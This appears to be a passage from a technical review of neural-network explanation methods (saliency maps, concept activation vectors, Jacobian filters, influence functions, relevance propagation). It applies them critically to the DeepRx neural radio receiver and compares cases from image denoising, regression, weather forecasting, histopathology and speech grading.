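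Noise alone is a more natural baseline, since a receiver gets only noise when the transmitter is off. The user would average the result over many noise samples and check that the soft bits for those samples are close to zero. This check suits the receiver better than the zebra classifier, because zero is a neutral value for a soft bit but not for a class logit.

### Examples of a continuous quantity

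A user can't collect examples with and without a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), as she would for stripes, because every received signal has one. She could use signals with an SNR above 15 dB as positives and those below 0 dB as negatives, but other thresholds might give a different direction.

Suppose a layer's average activation is (0, 0) at an SNR of −10 dB, (2, 0) at 5 dB and (2, 2) at 20 dB. Comparing the two lower levels gives the direction (1, 0), and comparing the two higher ones gives (0, 1). Comparing the lowest and highest gives (0.71, 0.71), which matches neither. The label "higher SNR" would fit all three directions. In their clustering study, Tuononen and colleagues point out that a conventional receiver adapts gradually as the noise changes, without switching to a different procedure at some threshold. They found that DeepRx's activations also form a continuous path ordered by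 SNR rather than separate groups.

Photographs have continuous properties too, such as brightness or a person's age, and radio signals have properties that are either present or absent. In the signals that Honkala and colleagues simulated, several properties could serve as concepts: whether there was interference from a neighbouring radio cell, whether a block had pilots in one time slot or two, and whether the channel had a direct line of sight between transmitter and receiver.

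The examples for interference could even be better than those for stripes, because a simulator can produce the same bits, channel and noise with and without interference, while nobody can photograph the same animal with and without its stripes. The user still has to consider what else changes. Interference as strong as the noise doubles the total disturbance, which lowers the ratio of signal to disturbance by 3 dB, so a CAV from these pairs would point partly towards "worse reception". A fairer negative set would have twice the noise and no interference.

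A network may not be able to detect a property that has a name and a setting in the simulator. In the clustering study, the delay spread ranged from 10 to 300 nanoseconds, and the signal had a bandwidth of 5.76 MHz. Tuononen and colleagues calculate a time resolution of 1/5.76 MHz, about 174 nanoseconds, and conclude that the network can't distinguish echoes closer together than this. That limit is less strict than it sounds, because the phase difference between two echoes 100 nanoseconds apart changes by about 207 degrees from one edge of the band to the other, which leaves a visible ripple if the noise is low. But a user who tests delay spread should first check whether any method can recover it from a single block. If none can, a failed CAV is weak evidence about the network.

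She also can't check the examples by eye. The pinstripes under "CEO" were obvious in the pictures, but radio grids sorted by a CAV would all look like speckle. She would have to compare the simulator's settings for the blocks at the top and bottom of the list instead.

### Reading a row of the Jacobian as a filter

Networks that remove noise from photographs have thousands of outputs and no classes, yet engineers have learned a good deal from their Jacobians. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, a ReLU network's output is

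*f*(*y*) = *Ay* + *b*

where *y* is the noisy image, *A* is the Jacobian at that image and *b* collects the effects of the constants in the layers. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed all these constants. The term *b* then disappears, and each output pixel is exactly a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, with its weights in one row of *A*.

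For example, suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 4, 6, 20 and 22, and the row for the first output is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The output is 5. An engineer can see that the network averages the two pixels on one side of an edge and ignores those on the other. Mohan and colleagues found this pattern in real photographs, and the network averaged over a larger area when the noise was stronger. The Wiener filter, a classical method of removing noise, does the same, so they could compare the network with an established theory.

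A singular value decomposition makes it unnecessary to inspect every row of the Jacobian. It splits the matrix into pairs of input and output patterns and gives each pair a strength. For ten noisy photographs, most strengths were close to zero, which means the network discarded most of the input. The output patterns with substantial strengths resembled features of the clean image. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) adds that small strengths are informative even in a network that keeps its additive constants (bias terms), because they show which small changes to the input barely affect the output.

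Whether the weights add up to the output in this way depends on how the output responds to scale. Suppose that multiplying the whole input by *a* multiplies the output by *aᵏ*. Differentiating *f*(*ay*) = *aᵏf*(*y*) with respect to *a* and setting *a* = 1 gives

Σ *yᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*yᵢ* = *k* × *f*(*y*)

In a denoiser without constants, doubling the input doubles the output, so *k* = 1 and the products of gradient and input add up to the output. In the one-pilot receiver, doubling both received values leaves the estimate unchanged, so *k* = 0 and the products add up to zero. The product is 1 for the data and −1 for the pilot at any signal strength. These scores make sense for a ratio, but a user who expected them to add up to the estimate would think something had gone wrong.

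The property also doesn't depend on a special kind of layer. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, subtract the image's mean *m*, divide by its standard deviation *s*, apply any network *g* and then undo both steps:

*f*(*y*) = *s* × *g*((*y* − *m*)/*s*) + *m*

Doubling the input now doubles the output even if *g* is a transformer, so the rows are again exact filters. Adding a constant to every pixel adds the same constant to every output, so the weights in each row add up to one. In Saied and Fleuret's example, a transformer trained on stronger noise has diffuse filters, while the wrapped version's filters follow the edges.

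A row of the Jacobian gives the weights for one image, and the network computes those weights from the same pixels. The row therefore shows which pixels the network averaged but not how it detected the edge. This information is still useful, and not only for photographs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence driven mask design for self-supervised seismic denoising* (2023) uses the Jacobian of a network without constants to find the noisy samples that contribute to an output, then hides those samples while training a second network.

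Radio engineers also have reference solutions. *Deep Learning for MIMO Channel Estimation* (2019) proves that, in a linear system, a ReLU network for estimating the channel approaches the linear estimator with the smallest mean squared error as training data grows. An engineer could compare that estimator's weights with a row of the network's Jacobian. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the network is faulty, because two functions with similar outputs can have quite different derivatives, but she could use it to decide where to look for faults.

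DeepRx does not exactly fit either scaling rule, because it keeps its constants and produces soft bits rather than a cleaned-up signal. Its rows are therefore sensitivities rather than literal filters. Honkala and colleagues chose convolutions because the channel affects neighbouring cells in strongly correlated ways, so an engineer would expect a soft bit to depend mainly on its own cell and on nearby cells and pilots. A row with its largest entries at the far end of the band would need an explanation.

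### Three separate obstacles

The claim that most standard methods fail on "non-semantic" inputs is therefore too broad. Both of the 2025 papers by Tuononen's group cite other publications for it rather than testing it, and some of the difficulties attributed to the inputs have other causes. The input may be hard for people to read, the network may have no named output, or the relevant properties may be continuous, and a network can have any one of these problems without the others.

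| Network | Can people read the input? | Is there one named output? | Are the relevant properties present or absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra classifier | Yes | Yes | Often, as with stripes |
| Age estimator for photographs | Yes | Yes | Rarely, since wrinkles and grey hair come in degrees |
| Denoiser for photographs | Yes | No | No, for noise level |
| Classifier for types of radio modulation | Not by eye | Yes | Often, as with interference |
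| DeepRx | Only the pilot positions | No | Yes for interference, no for SNR |

The obstacles also differ in which methods they affect. A saliency map is hard to interpret if people can't read the input, but they can still compute a CAV if a simulator or measuring instrument can label the examples. A continuous property is a problem for a CAV but not for a saliency map, which doesn't use a concept. The lack of a named output affects both methods because both differentiate a single number.

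In their survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim more narrowly that raw saliency maps are insufficient for wireless tasks unless someone translates them into terms such as channel statistics or modulation patterns. This seems right, and engineers already have some of these terms. Tuononen, Penttinen and Hautamäki themselves suggest studying which subcarriers and time slots affect predictions most. For example, an engineer could plot DeepRx's sensitivity against the distance to the nearest pilot and understand the result without recognising anything in the grid, though she would still have to decide which of the 10,752 soft bits to explain.

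## Applying explanation methods to a neural radio receiver

DeepRx uses one network to do what a conventional receiver does in three steps: estimating the channel, correcting the data symbols for its effect, and converting them into soft bits.

Honkala and colleagues built DeepRx from 11 residual blocks, which are small groups of layers that add their result to their input. The network has about 1.2 million weights. Unlike GoogLeNet, it keeps the grid at full size through the last layer, because it outputs separate soft bits for every cell.

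A simulator supplied 500,000 blocks, 60% of them for training. For each data bit, the loss was −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the value the transmitter sent. For example, if the network assigns 90% probability to a 1, the loss is 0.11 if the transmitter sent a 1 and 2.3 if it sent a 0. Honkala and colleagues trained on six simulated channel models and tested on four others, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising features specific to one model.

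### Experiments with altered signals

DeepRx worked so well that its designers wanted to know why. The table shows the share of bits that each of four receivers got wrong at an SNR of 15 to 20 dB without interference.

| Receiver | Pilots in one time slot | Pilots in two time slots |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11.0% | 0.26% |
| Restricted network | 7.0% | 0.13% |
| DeepRx | 0.045% | 0.042% |
| Conventional, given the true channel | 0.045% | 0.048% |

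With pilots in a single slot, DeepRx did as well as a receiver that knew the channel exactly. Honkala and colleagues used the restricted network to help find out why. Its deep layers saw only the pilots, and a few small layers then processed each data cell separately. When the deep layers could see the data cells too, the same design performed like DeepRx. Most of the advantage therefore depends on looking at many data symbols together, even though the receiver doesn't know their values in advance.

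Neighbouring data symbols can help because the receiver knows which points are possible and roughly how often each occurs. To test whether DeepRx uses this knowledge, the researchers divided each block into quarters and filled each quarter with copies of one symbol, leaving the pilots unchanged. With four possible points per symbol, DeepRx did only slightly worse than usual. With 16 possible points, it failed and did clearly worse than the restricted network. It still got the two bits that encode a symbol's quadrant wrong only 0.9% of the time, but it got the two that encode the position within the quadrant wrong 34% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

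This pattern could arise if a receiver rescales each region to a fixed average squared distance from the centre. Suppose the 16 points have coordinates of ±1 and ±3, which gives an average of 10, and the receiver rescales every region to match it. In a region where every symbol is (3, 3), the average is 18, so the receiver shrinks each symbol to about (2.24, 2.24). In a region where every symbol is (1, 1), the average is 2, so the receiver stretches each symbol to the same position. The symbols stay in the same quadrant, but the inner and outer points now coincide. With only four points, all at the same distance from the centre, rescaling would not make different points coincide.

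Some of the errors may have occurred because DeepRx wasn't trained on blocks like these, but that doesn't easily explain why the quadrant bits stayed so accurate. Honkala and colleagues concluded that DeepRx uses the local mix of symbols to estimate their strength. Of all the explanations of the network's behavior, this one seems to have the best support.

Their comparison with an iterative receiver is weaker evidence. That receiver guesses the symbols, treats its guesses as extra pilots, and repeats this 40 times. On a simplified channel with one pilot, both it and an enlarged version of DeepRx identified the channel almost perfectly. But two procedures can compute the same answers in different ways, and Honkala and colleagues say that exactly what happens inside a trained network is an open question.

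The researchers found all this without using saliency maps or CAVs, but they needed radio theory to know that changing the mix of symbols was worth trying.

### A claim without a test

Tuononen and colleagues claim that non-semantic inputs make "most standard interpretability methods ineffective", citing a book on explainable AI for communications and a 2022 article on the state and challenges of explainable AI in 6G. No published study seems to have run TCAV or a saliency map on a neural receiver, so the claim rests on argument for now.

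For at least one method, the argument can be made precise. DeepRx's last step computes each soft bit from the activations in its own cell,

*L*(cell) = Σₖ *wₖ* × *Aₖ*(cell) + constant

where *Aₖ* is the grid for detector *k*. Suppose a user applies Grad-CAM to this layer to explain one soft bit. The gradient is *wₖ* in that bit's cell and zero in the other 4,367, so averaging over the grid gives *wₖ*/4,368. Grad-CAM then applies these weights to every cell. Apart from the scale and the constant, the map's value in each cell is that cell's own soft bit, with negative values set to zero. The user asked about one bit and got a picture of the others.

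This failure comes from the kind of layer the network ends in, not from the input being hard to read. A network that removes noise from photographs would have the same problem if it ended in the same kind of layer. The plain gradient would avoid the problem because it is computed all the way back to the input.

### Reading the signal-to-noise ratio from the activations

In their 2024 study, Tuononen and colleagues at Nokia started from quantities that engineers already use. They trained a second network, the explainer, to predict a block's SNR (between −10 and 25 dB) from activations inside a small version of DeepRx. They trained separate explainers for different layers and for individual channels (in the machine-learning sense) of one layer. They took a lower squared prediction error to mean that the activations contained more information about SNR.

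The middle layers were the most informative. In one early layer, channels 46 and 57 were much less informative than the other 62. The results were reasonably stable across ten data splits and ten random starts of the training. But about a third of the test blocks accounted for over 80% of the total error in that early layer, so the ranking of channels depends heavily on these difficult blocks.

Tuononen and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to remove channels 46 and 57 without harming the receiver. They didn't test this, and the prediction errors alone don't justify removing the channels. A channel that carried only the phase of the pilots would be of little use for predicting SNR but still essential for recovering the bits.

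It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a receiver uses a concept because the concept can be read from its activations. Suppose a layer has two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *b* equals the SNR in decibels and the later layers compute a soft bit as 2*a*. An explainer could read the SNR from *b*, yet changing *b* would have no effect on the soft bit. Like TCAV's classifier, the SNR study tests whether a concept can be found in the activations. It has no counterpart to TCAV's directional derivative, which tests whether the output responds to the concept.

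The explainer is also a capable network, with four residual blocks and four further layers, compared with five residual blocks in the receiver it examines. It may compute the SNR itself from activations that merely preserve the signal. Some of the information is already in the raw input. If the wanted signal always arrives with a power of 1, the total power is 11 at −10 dB, 2 at 0 dB and 1.1 at 10 dB, so total power alone gives a fair estimate when the SNR is low. Training an explainer on the raw input, or on a DeepRx with random weights, would show how much of the result depends on what DeepRx learned. The study instead used a standard statistical estimator of shared information as its baseline. This gave values at or near zero, probably because there were too many activations for it to handle.

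There is still good reason to expect DeepRx to use the SNR. The conventional formula that Honkala and colleagues give for a soft bit divides by the noise power:

soft bit ≈ (*d*₁² − *d*₀²) / *σ*²

Here *d*₁ and *d*₀ are the distances from the corrected symbol to the nearest points that stand for 1 and for 0, *σ*² is the noise power, and a positive value means 0. With points at 1 (for a 0) and −1 (for a 1), a symbol at 0.5 gives a numerator of 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. The soft bit is then 2 if the noise power is 1, and 8 if it is 0.25. DeepRx also has to produce sensible confidences, because the decoder depends on them. A researcher could therefore change the part of the activations that predicts SNR and check whether the soft bits grow or shrink as they do in the formula.

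The explainers failed for two other quantities, delay spread and transmitter speed, which Tuononen and colleagues tested in an appendix to the clustering study. The explainers fitted their training data but not new blocks, and for delay spread they mostly predicted values near the average. The paper attributes the delay-spread result to too narrow a bandwidth, but that explanation has problems, as the previous section described. For speed, it points out that conventional methods combine tens of slots for an estimate, whereas DeepRx gets only one. Yet DeepRx handled speeds of roughly 135 km/h in the original tests. A network can compensate for the effects of motion in each block without computing the speed, in which case an engineer would be looking for a concept the network doesn't have.

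### Clusters that did not form

An explainer can only test for a quantity that someone has chosen. The clustering study aimed to find the network's own groupings first. Its method, Neural Activation Patterns, averages each channel of a layer over the grid, which reduces each block to a short list of numbers. It then groups blocks with similar lists. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, forms groups where the lists are densely packed and leaves the other blocks unassigned. Tuononen and colleagues also tested a refined version that records how each channel's values are distributed instead of only their average.

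The original method, at the settings its inventors recommend, left 59–97% of the radio blocks unassigned, and the share grew with the amount of data. The refinements didn't solve this. Other settings left far fewer blocks unassigned, but nearly all the assigned blocks fell into one large cluster, and two standard measures of cluster quality were close to zero.

When the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions, the points formed the continuous path ordered by SNR that the previous section mentioned. A clustering algorithm needs gaps between groups, and this path has none. The refined method produced two paths, which merged where the SNR was low.

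The drawing came from UMAP, a program that compresses long lists of numbers into a plane and can distort their arrangement. Tuononen and colleagues found UMAP too unstable to use before clustering. The ordering by SNR is more believable than the number of paths because the explainers also identified SNR, using a different method.

An earlier thesis from the same project shows how wording can hide this continuity. Vu's *Learned layer-level concepts in the machine learning model on the physical layer* reports that SNR characterises the most prominent concepts in the network, while speed was not shown to be a key one. The later paper, which Vu co-wrote, reports that no distinct concepts emerged. An algorithm can divide a continuous path into pieces, each with its own typical SNR, but a different setting may divide it elsewhere.

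Tuononen and colleagues ran the same procedure on ResNet-50, the photograph classifier, and at the recommended settings it left 73–95% of the images unassigned. The procedure didn't do much better on photographs than on radio, which suggests that non-semantic inputs weren't the main reason it failed on radio and that a good part of the problem lies in the clustering. The photographs aren't a perfect control, since the full sample had only about 13 images for each of the 1,000 classes and a cluster needed at least five.

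#### Using the clusters to detect unfamiliar signals

The clusters might be useful even without names. If new blocks fall outside all of them, the conditions may differ from those the receiver was trained on. To test this, the researchers simulated blocks with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, whereas DeepRx's training data covered 10 to 300 nanoseconds.

| Version | Unfamiliar blocks placed in a cluster | Normal blocks placed in a cluster |
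|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6% | 91.8% |
| Refined | Two blocks | 79.0% |

The refined version caught almost every unfamiliar block, but it also rejected 21% of the normal ones, compared with 8.2% for the original. Tuononen and colleagues take this as a sign that it handles uncertainty better. But with equal numbers of normal and unfamiliar blocks, the original would be right 88% of the time and the refined version about 89%. Unfamiliar blocks would probably be rarer in practice. If 100 of every 10,000 blocks were unfamiliar, the refined version would catch about 15 more of them than the original, but it would raise about 2,080 false alarms instead of about 810.

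This was the only scenario they tested. Although the attempt to predict delay spread failed, the activations evidently respond when the echoes are long enough, so the network is sensitive to delay spread in at least some cases.

### Adding noise to find the subcarriers that matter

Other researchers have explained a smaller part of a receiver, the channel estimator, which outputs an estimate of the channel on every subcarrier rather than bits. *Towards Explainable AI for Channel Estimation in Wireless Communications* (2023) describes the intuition behind their method, XAI-CHEST: if the estimator relies on a subcarrier, strong noise there should make its estimates worse.

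A second network chooses a noise weight *bₖ* between 0 and 1 for each input. Xiao and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2026 survey. The trained estimator stays fixed, and the second network learns to minimise

squared error of the channel estimate − *λ* × Σₖ log *bₖ*

The error term pushes the noise down, the logarithm pushes it up, and the constant *λ* sets the balance between them. An input counts as relevant if it has to stay clean and irrelevant if it ends up with heavy noise.

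When the estimator is linear, this has an exact solution. Independent noise of variance 1 on input *k*, multiplied by *bₖ*, adds *bₖ*² × *Jₖ*² to the expected squared error, where *Jₖ* is the length of column *k* of the Jacobian, the column with the derivatives of all outputs with respect to that input. Setting the derivative of *bₖ*²*Jₖ*² − *λ* log *bₖ* to zero gives

*bₖ* = √(*λ*/2) / *Jₖ*

up to the maximum of 1. With *λ* = 0.02, an input whose column has length 1 gets a noise weight of 0.1, and one whose column has length 0.2 gets 0.5. The noise mask is therefore a saliency map turned upside down. In a nonlinear estimator, the noise also probes values further from the original input than a gradient does.

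The squared error covers all the outputs, so nobody has to pick one. An engineer can also read the result, because she knows what each subcarrier is.

Gizzini, Medjahdi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Enhancing Efficiency of DL-based Channel Estimation*, nevertheless agree with much of the Nokia argument. They say that explanation methods from other parts of networking can't transfer to this task because its inputs contain no clear discriminative features. They also reject SHAP, which works well with inputs such as the number of connected users, on the grounds that a channel estimator has no predefined features and too many inputs. Their own method then treats the subcarriers as features and computes a relevance for each.

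They applied it to an estimator that refines a conventional estimate with three hidden layers of 15 units. In their simulations, using only the relevant subcarriers lowered the bit error rate and let them remove hidden layers. This result is useful for engineering, but it has the same weakness as ROAR as evidence about the original estimator, because an estimator trained on fewer inputs is a new network. Comparing it with an estimator trained on an equally large random set of subcarriers would show how much the selection contributes.

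### Tracing errors to training examples

Influence functions explain a prediction by the training data instead of the input. They estimate how the loss on a test block would change if one training block counted slightly more:

influence = −∇ℓ(test) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training)

Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(training) predicts how the weights would move, and the test gradient converts that movement into a change in test loss. A negative influence means the training block helps.

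A model with a single weight *θ*, trained on the values 1, 2 and 6 with a loss of ½(*θ* − value)², learns their average, 3, and *H* is 1. For a test value of 2, the test gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The training gradients are 2, 1 and −3, so the influences are −2, −1 and 3. Giving more weight to the 1 or the 2 would move the average towards the test value, while giving more weight to the 6 would move it away.

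This avoids the problem with thousands of outputs, because the loss is a single number in which the effects of random bits don't cancel. DeepRx has too many weights to compute *H* in full, so in their influence-function study Tuononen and colleagues approximated it using its 40 leading directions.

The researchers picked the test block on which DeepRx did worst relative to an ideal receiver that knew the true channel, found the 50 most helpful training blocks, and trained DeepRx a little more on them. If DeepRx has an error rate of 0.3% and the ideal receiver 0.2%, the relative gap is 0.5, and lowering DeepRx's error rate to 0.25% halves it. Three training steps on helpful blocks reduced the gap by 47.8% on average, compared with 13.9% for randomly chosen blocks.

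That figure overstates the method's performance, because Tuononen and colleagues had tried eight ways of calculating influence on the same test block, and 47.8% was the best result for the network trained on the full training set. The others ranged from 10.4% to 37.4%, and three did no better than random selection. They chose this version partly because it also did well with a quarter of the training data, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but a fair comparison would use test blocks that weren't used to make the choice.

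The advantage over random blocks also disappeared after about 15 steps. When the researchers tried to improve several blocks at once, selecting by influence did no better than random selection on those blocks and did worse on others.

A list of helpful blocks is an incomplete explanation. Someone who sees that a misclassified husky resembles training photographs of wolves on snow learns something immediately. An engineer looking at fifty radio grids would have to compare the simulator's settings to find out what they share, as she would with grids sorted by a CAV. If most of the grids had a high Doppler spread and pilots in only one slot, for example, she would know what kind of data to add.

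### Radio tasks with named classes

Xiao and colleagues recommend many of the methods doubted in the Nokia papers. They say explanations of this part of a radio system should show which pilots, subcarriers or patches of the grid determine the output. They suggest SHAP, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, and covering parts of the input to see what changes. For channel estimators they propose SHAP on the pilots, which Gizzini and colleagues had ruled out as inefficient.

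Most of these are proposals, and the survey often describes what a method "can" reveal without reporting that anyone has tried it. It proposes sensible tests, such as deleting the highlighted inputs and checking that the map stays stable when the noise or the channel changes. It also cites a study of networks whose activation maps looked interpretable, but which relied too much on signal power and performed badly under realistic conditions. The recommendation therefore offers another view on the Nokia claim but does not refute it.

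Classifiers of radio signals provide firmer evidence. *Noise-Aware Ensemble Learning for Efficient Radar Modulation Recognition* (2024) computes gradient maps for a network that identifies a radar pulse's modulation, the pattern by which the transmitter varies the pulse. The input is an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The paper compares maps for correctly classified and misclassified pulses of the same type, and finds that the distribution of the map depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Although noise and interference affect radar signals too, the user has a class name to explain and axes she can read.

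Modulation classifiers can also use named concepts directly. Xiao and colleagues describe a concept bottleneck model, which splits the network in two:

*c* = *g*(*x*) and *y* = *f*(*c*)

In a concept bottleneck model, *g* turns the raw signal *x* into a list of predefined physical concepts *c*, and *f* chooses the class *y* from that list alone. One concept could be the number of different distances from the centre at which constellation points lie, which is one for standard QPSK and three for square 16-QAM. With TCAV, a user has to test whether a trained network responds to a concept, whereas in a bottleneck model the signal can affect the class only through the concepts. Each concept's name is still only as trustworthy as *g*'s predictions for it.

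The designer has to choose the concepts before training and supply their values for the training signals, which is easy with a simulator. A few concepts can be enough to determine a modulation type, since it is one choice from a short list. DeepRx would be hard to rebuild this way because a receiver has to output thousands of bits, which the transmitter can send in any combination, and a short list of physical properties can't encode them. The data would have to bypass the bottleneck, so the concepts would explain only part of what the receiver does.

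## Adapting the methods to other signals and to continuous outputs

A neural receiver lacks most of what makes a zebra classifier easy to explain. Networks in other fields often lack only one or two of these things, and researchers there have found ways to supply what is missing. The radio studies suggest that success may depend less on the type of data than on having a meaningful number to explain and named quantities to explain it with, and cases from these other fields can test that guess.

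### Detail in one patch of an image

A super-resolution network enlarges a small photograph and fills in detail. Its output is a grid of pixel values without class names. A user could compute a saliency map by differentiating one output pixel, but the map would reveal very little because that pixel's brightness depends mostly on the brightness of the same spot in the input. In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) instead explained how much edge and texture the network produced in a 16 by 16 pixel patch of the output.

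Their detector, *D*, adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels in the patch. Anyone who builds one should add the sizes of the differences and ignore their signs. In a striped row with the values 0, 10, 0 and 10, the sizes add up to 30, but the signed differences (10, −10 and 10) add up to only 10, because a rise and a fall cancel. The score for input pixel *i* is then a version of integrated gradients:

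*LAMᵢ* = ∫₀¹ ∂*D*(*F*(*γ*(*t*)))/∂*γᵢ* × ∂*γᵢ*/∂*t* d*t*

Here *F* is the network and *γ*(*t*) is the input at stage *t* of a path that starts from a blurred copy and gradually sharpens it. A black baseline works poorly for this question because a photograph halfway to black still has all its edges, at half the contrast. Blurring removes the edges and keeps the overall brightness. The scores still add up to the difference in detail between the two ends of the path, and 100 steps were enough to approximate the integral. A blurred baseline can still miss regions the network relied on, as a black one can. The middle of a blank wall scores 0 even if the network relied on the wall being blank.

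Gu and Dong measured how widely the scores spread with a diffusion index, 100 × (1 − *G*), where *G* is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The index is low when a few pixels hold most of the score. Across 48 networks and 150 difficult photographs, the correlation between the logarithm of the index and the quality of the enlarged images was above 0.8. They conclude that networks do better when they draw on more pixels. But 30 of the 48 networks were larger and smaller versions of two designs, and a larger network may produce better images for other reasons too. Two of the published designs, EDSR and RRDBNet, had the same accuracy despite indices of 3.0 and 13.4.

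The scores spread widely for regular patterns, such as the windows of a skyscraper, and stayed close to the patch for people and animals. The inputs are photographs, so anyone can see this in the maps once there is a sensible output to explain.

### A reference value with a unit

Regression networks predict a single named quantity, such as a price, an age or an energy, and users rarely want to compare it with zero. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues recommend in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) that users choose the reference value themselves and that the scores keep the unit of the prediction.

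Their example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, where the higher bid sets the price. With zero as the reference, SHAP averages over the orders in which the bids can be added and assigns 650 to the first bidder and 450 to the second. If the seller would have kept the item for anything below 1,000, a better question is why the price is 1,100 rather than 1,000. The first bidder then gets 100 and the second gets zero. Both sets of scores are in units of money because they add up to a difference in price, unlike the values of a plain gradient.

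Changing the reference is harder with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Subtracting 1,000 from the output changes only a constant in the last layer, and LRP does not explain constants, so the map stays essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose either training a new network to predict the difference from the reference or rewriting the last layers of the existing network without changing what it computes.

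In the auction example, a network can compute the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half their difference, which gives 1,000 + 100. The method lowers both activations, 2,000 and 200, by the same amount until they produce the reference output of 1,000. That takes a reduction of 100, which leaves 1,900 and 100. The sum and the difference then each contribute half of the output above the reference, whereas the difference contributed only 9% of the original output, so the explanation can now reflect what distinguishes the bidders.

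On five small data sets, the rewritten networks' scores had an average squared error at least 22% lower than the rescaled old LRP scores, measured against the much slower Shapley calculation. They still differed noticeably from the Shapley scores, with errors from 0.12 to 0.61 on a scale where random scores with the right total have an error of 1.

The researchers then explained the predictions of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, nearly the whole face supported an age above 10, but the support for an age above 80 came mainly from the area around the eyes. In a photograph of a baby, a hat became more important as the reference age rose, perhaps because the network processed it like white hair. Removing the hat and running the network again would test that guess.

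Their chemistry example shows a risk of retraining a network. The network predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. With a reference of zero, the atoms received most of the score. With a reference based on the average energy per atom, the bonds stood out, and stronger bonds scored higher, as chemists would expect. But the second set of scores came from a retrained network. When the researchers stretched one bond, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. The clearer scores may therefore describe a somewhat different calculation from the original network's.

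### One region of a weather map

Weather networks output grids of values. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) describes a network that estimates radar echoes from satellite images. To apply LRP, the researchers turned the output grid into a list and picked one pixel. For one sample, *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (2020) reports high LRP scores on dense clouds and cloud edges. A meteorologist can interpret these scores and explain why she chose the pixel, for example because it lies in a storm.

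*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) extends this to a region, applying LRP to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, for the 1987 storm. It sets the model's internal activations to zero outside the region of interest and traces the rest back to the input. The relevance for temperature, wind and pressure fell on the storm's head and fronts. In the baseline case, it fell on fixed features such as the topography of Scandinavia. The paper also hides the top 1% of pixels and measures how much the forecast changes.

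Choosing a region makes the location meaningful, but the method still explains a set of activations rather than a quantity such as the forecast wind speed. The scores therefore have no unit, and a user can't tell from them whether a highlighted front made the predicted wind stronger or weaker.

### Measurements instead of labels

Many medical concepts come in degrees, and an arbitrary cutoff between "present" and "absent" throws information away. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced TCAV's classifier with a linear regression:

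*c* ≈ *v* · *a* + constant

where *c* is a measurement of the input, such as the average area of the cell nuclei, *a* is the layer's activation, and *v* is the regression concept vector. The software chooses *v* to minimise the squared error over all the examples.

Regression would give a single direction in the earlier SNR example, where the average activation was (0, 0) at −10 dB, (2, 0) at 5 dB and (2, 2) at 20 dB. The equation *c* = 7.5*a*₁ + 7.5*a*₂ − 10 fits all three points exactly, so the direction is (0.71, 0.71). As before, this matches neither of the two steps the activation takes as the SNR rises. Regression removes the arbitrary cutoff but still assumes that one straight direction can represent the concept.

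Graziani and colleagues tested a network that classifies patches of breast tissue as tumour or not, with an accuracy of about 92%. They took six measurements of the nuclei from 300 patches in which people had already outlined them. For each concept they reported the TCAV score and a new one:

*Br* = *R*² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

*R*² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression captures. The *Br* scores were then scaled so that the largest had an absolute value of 1. Contrast, a measure of texture, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a *Br* of 0.25, so higher contrast tended to raise the tumour probability. Correlation, another texture measure, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a *Br* of −1, so higher correlation tended to lower the probability.

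Graziani and colleagues introduced *Br* partly because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities, but *Br* doesn't fully solve this. Doubling every sensitivity doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so *Br* stays the same. It measures how consistent an effect is across patches, weighted by how well the regression fits, which is still useful for rejecting bad concepts. For example, the network's activations barely predicted the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, and *Br* was close to zero, but an ordinary TCAV test would have accepted the concept at the study's threshold of 0.01.

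The user has to check the fit on new examples, as with a CAV classifier, and someone has to produce the measurements. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that concept labels take work to prepare, but clinicians can check the resulting explanations directly. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses such vectors during training, penalising activations that point away from the space they span. This pushes the network towards the chosen concepts rather than explaining what it had learned without them.

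### Bias in a speaking test

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studied networks that mark spoken English from 0 to 6. The output is one number that everyone involved understands. The researchers wanted to know whether it depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as a speaker's gender or first language. They computed ordinary CAVs from labelled speakers and replaced the TCAV score with

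*B* = average over speakers of [1 − cos(*v*, ∇score)]

where *v* is the CAV and ∇score is the gradient of the predicted mark. A value of 1 means that the two directions are perpendicular, so a small step along the CAV doesn't change the mark. Below 1 the step raises the mark, and above 1 it lowers it. There is no class of inputs to count over, so the average covers all speakers.

One grader used BERT, a language model, and received only a transcript. The other used Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and also received the audio. The table compares a late layer of the BERT grader with an earlier layer of the Whisper grader. A2 is an elementary level on the European scale for language skills.

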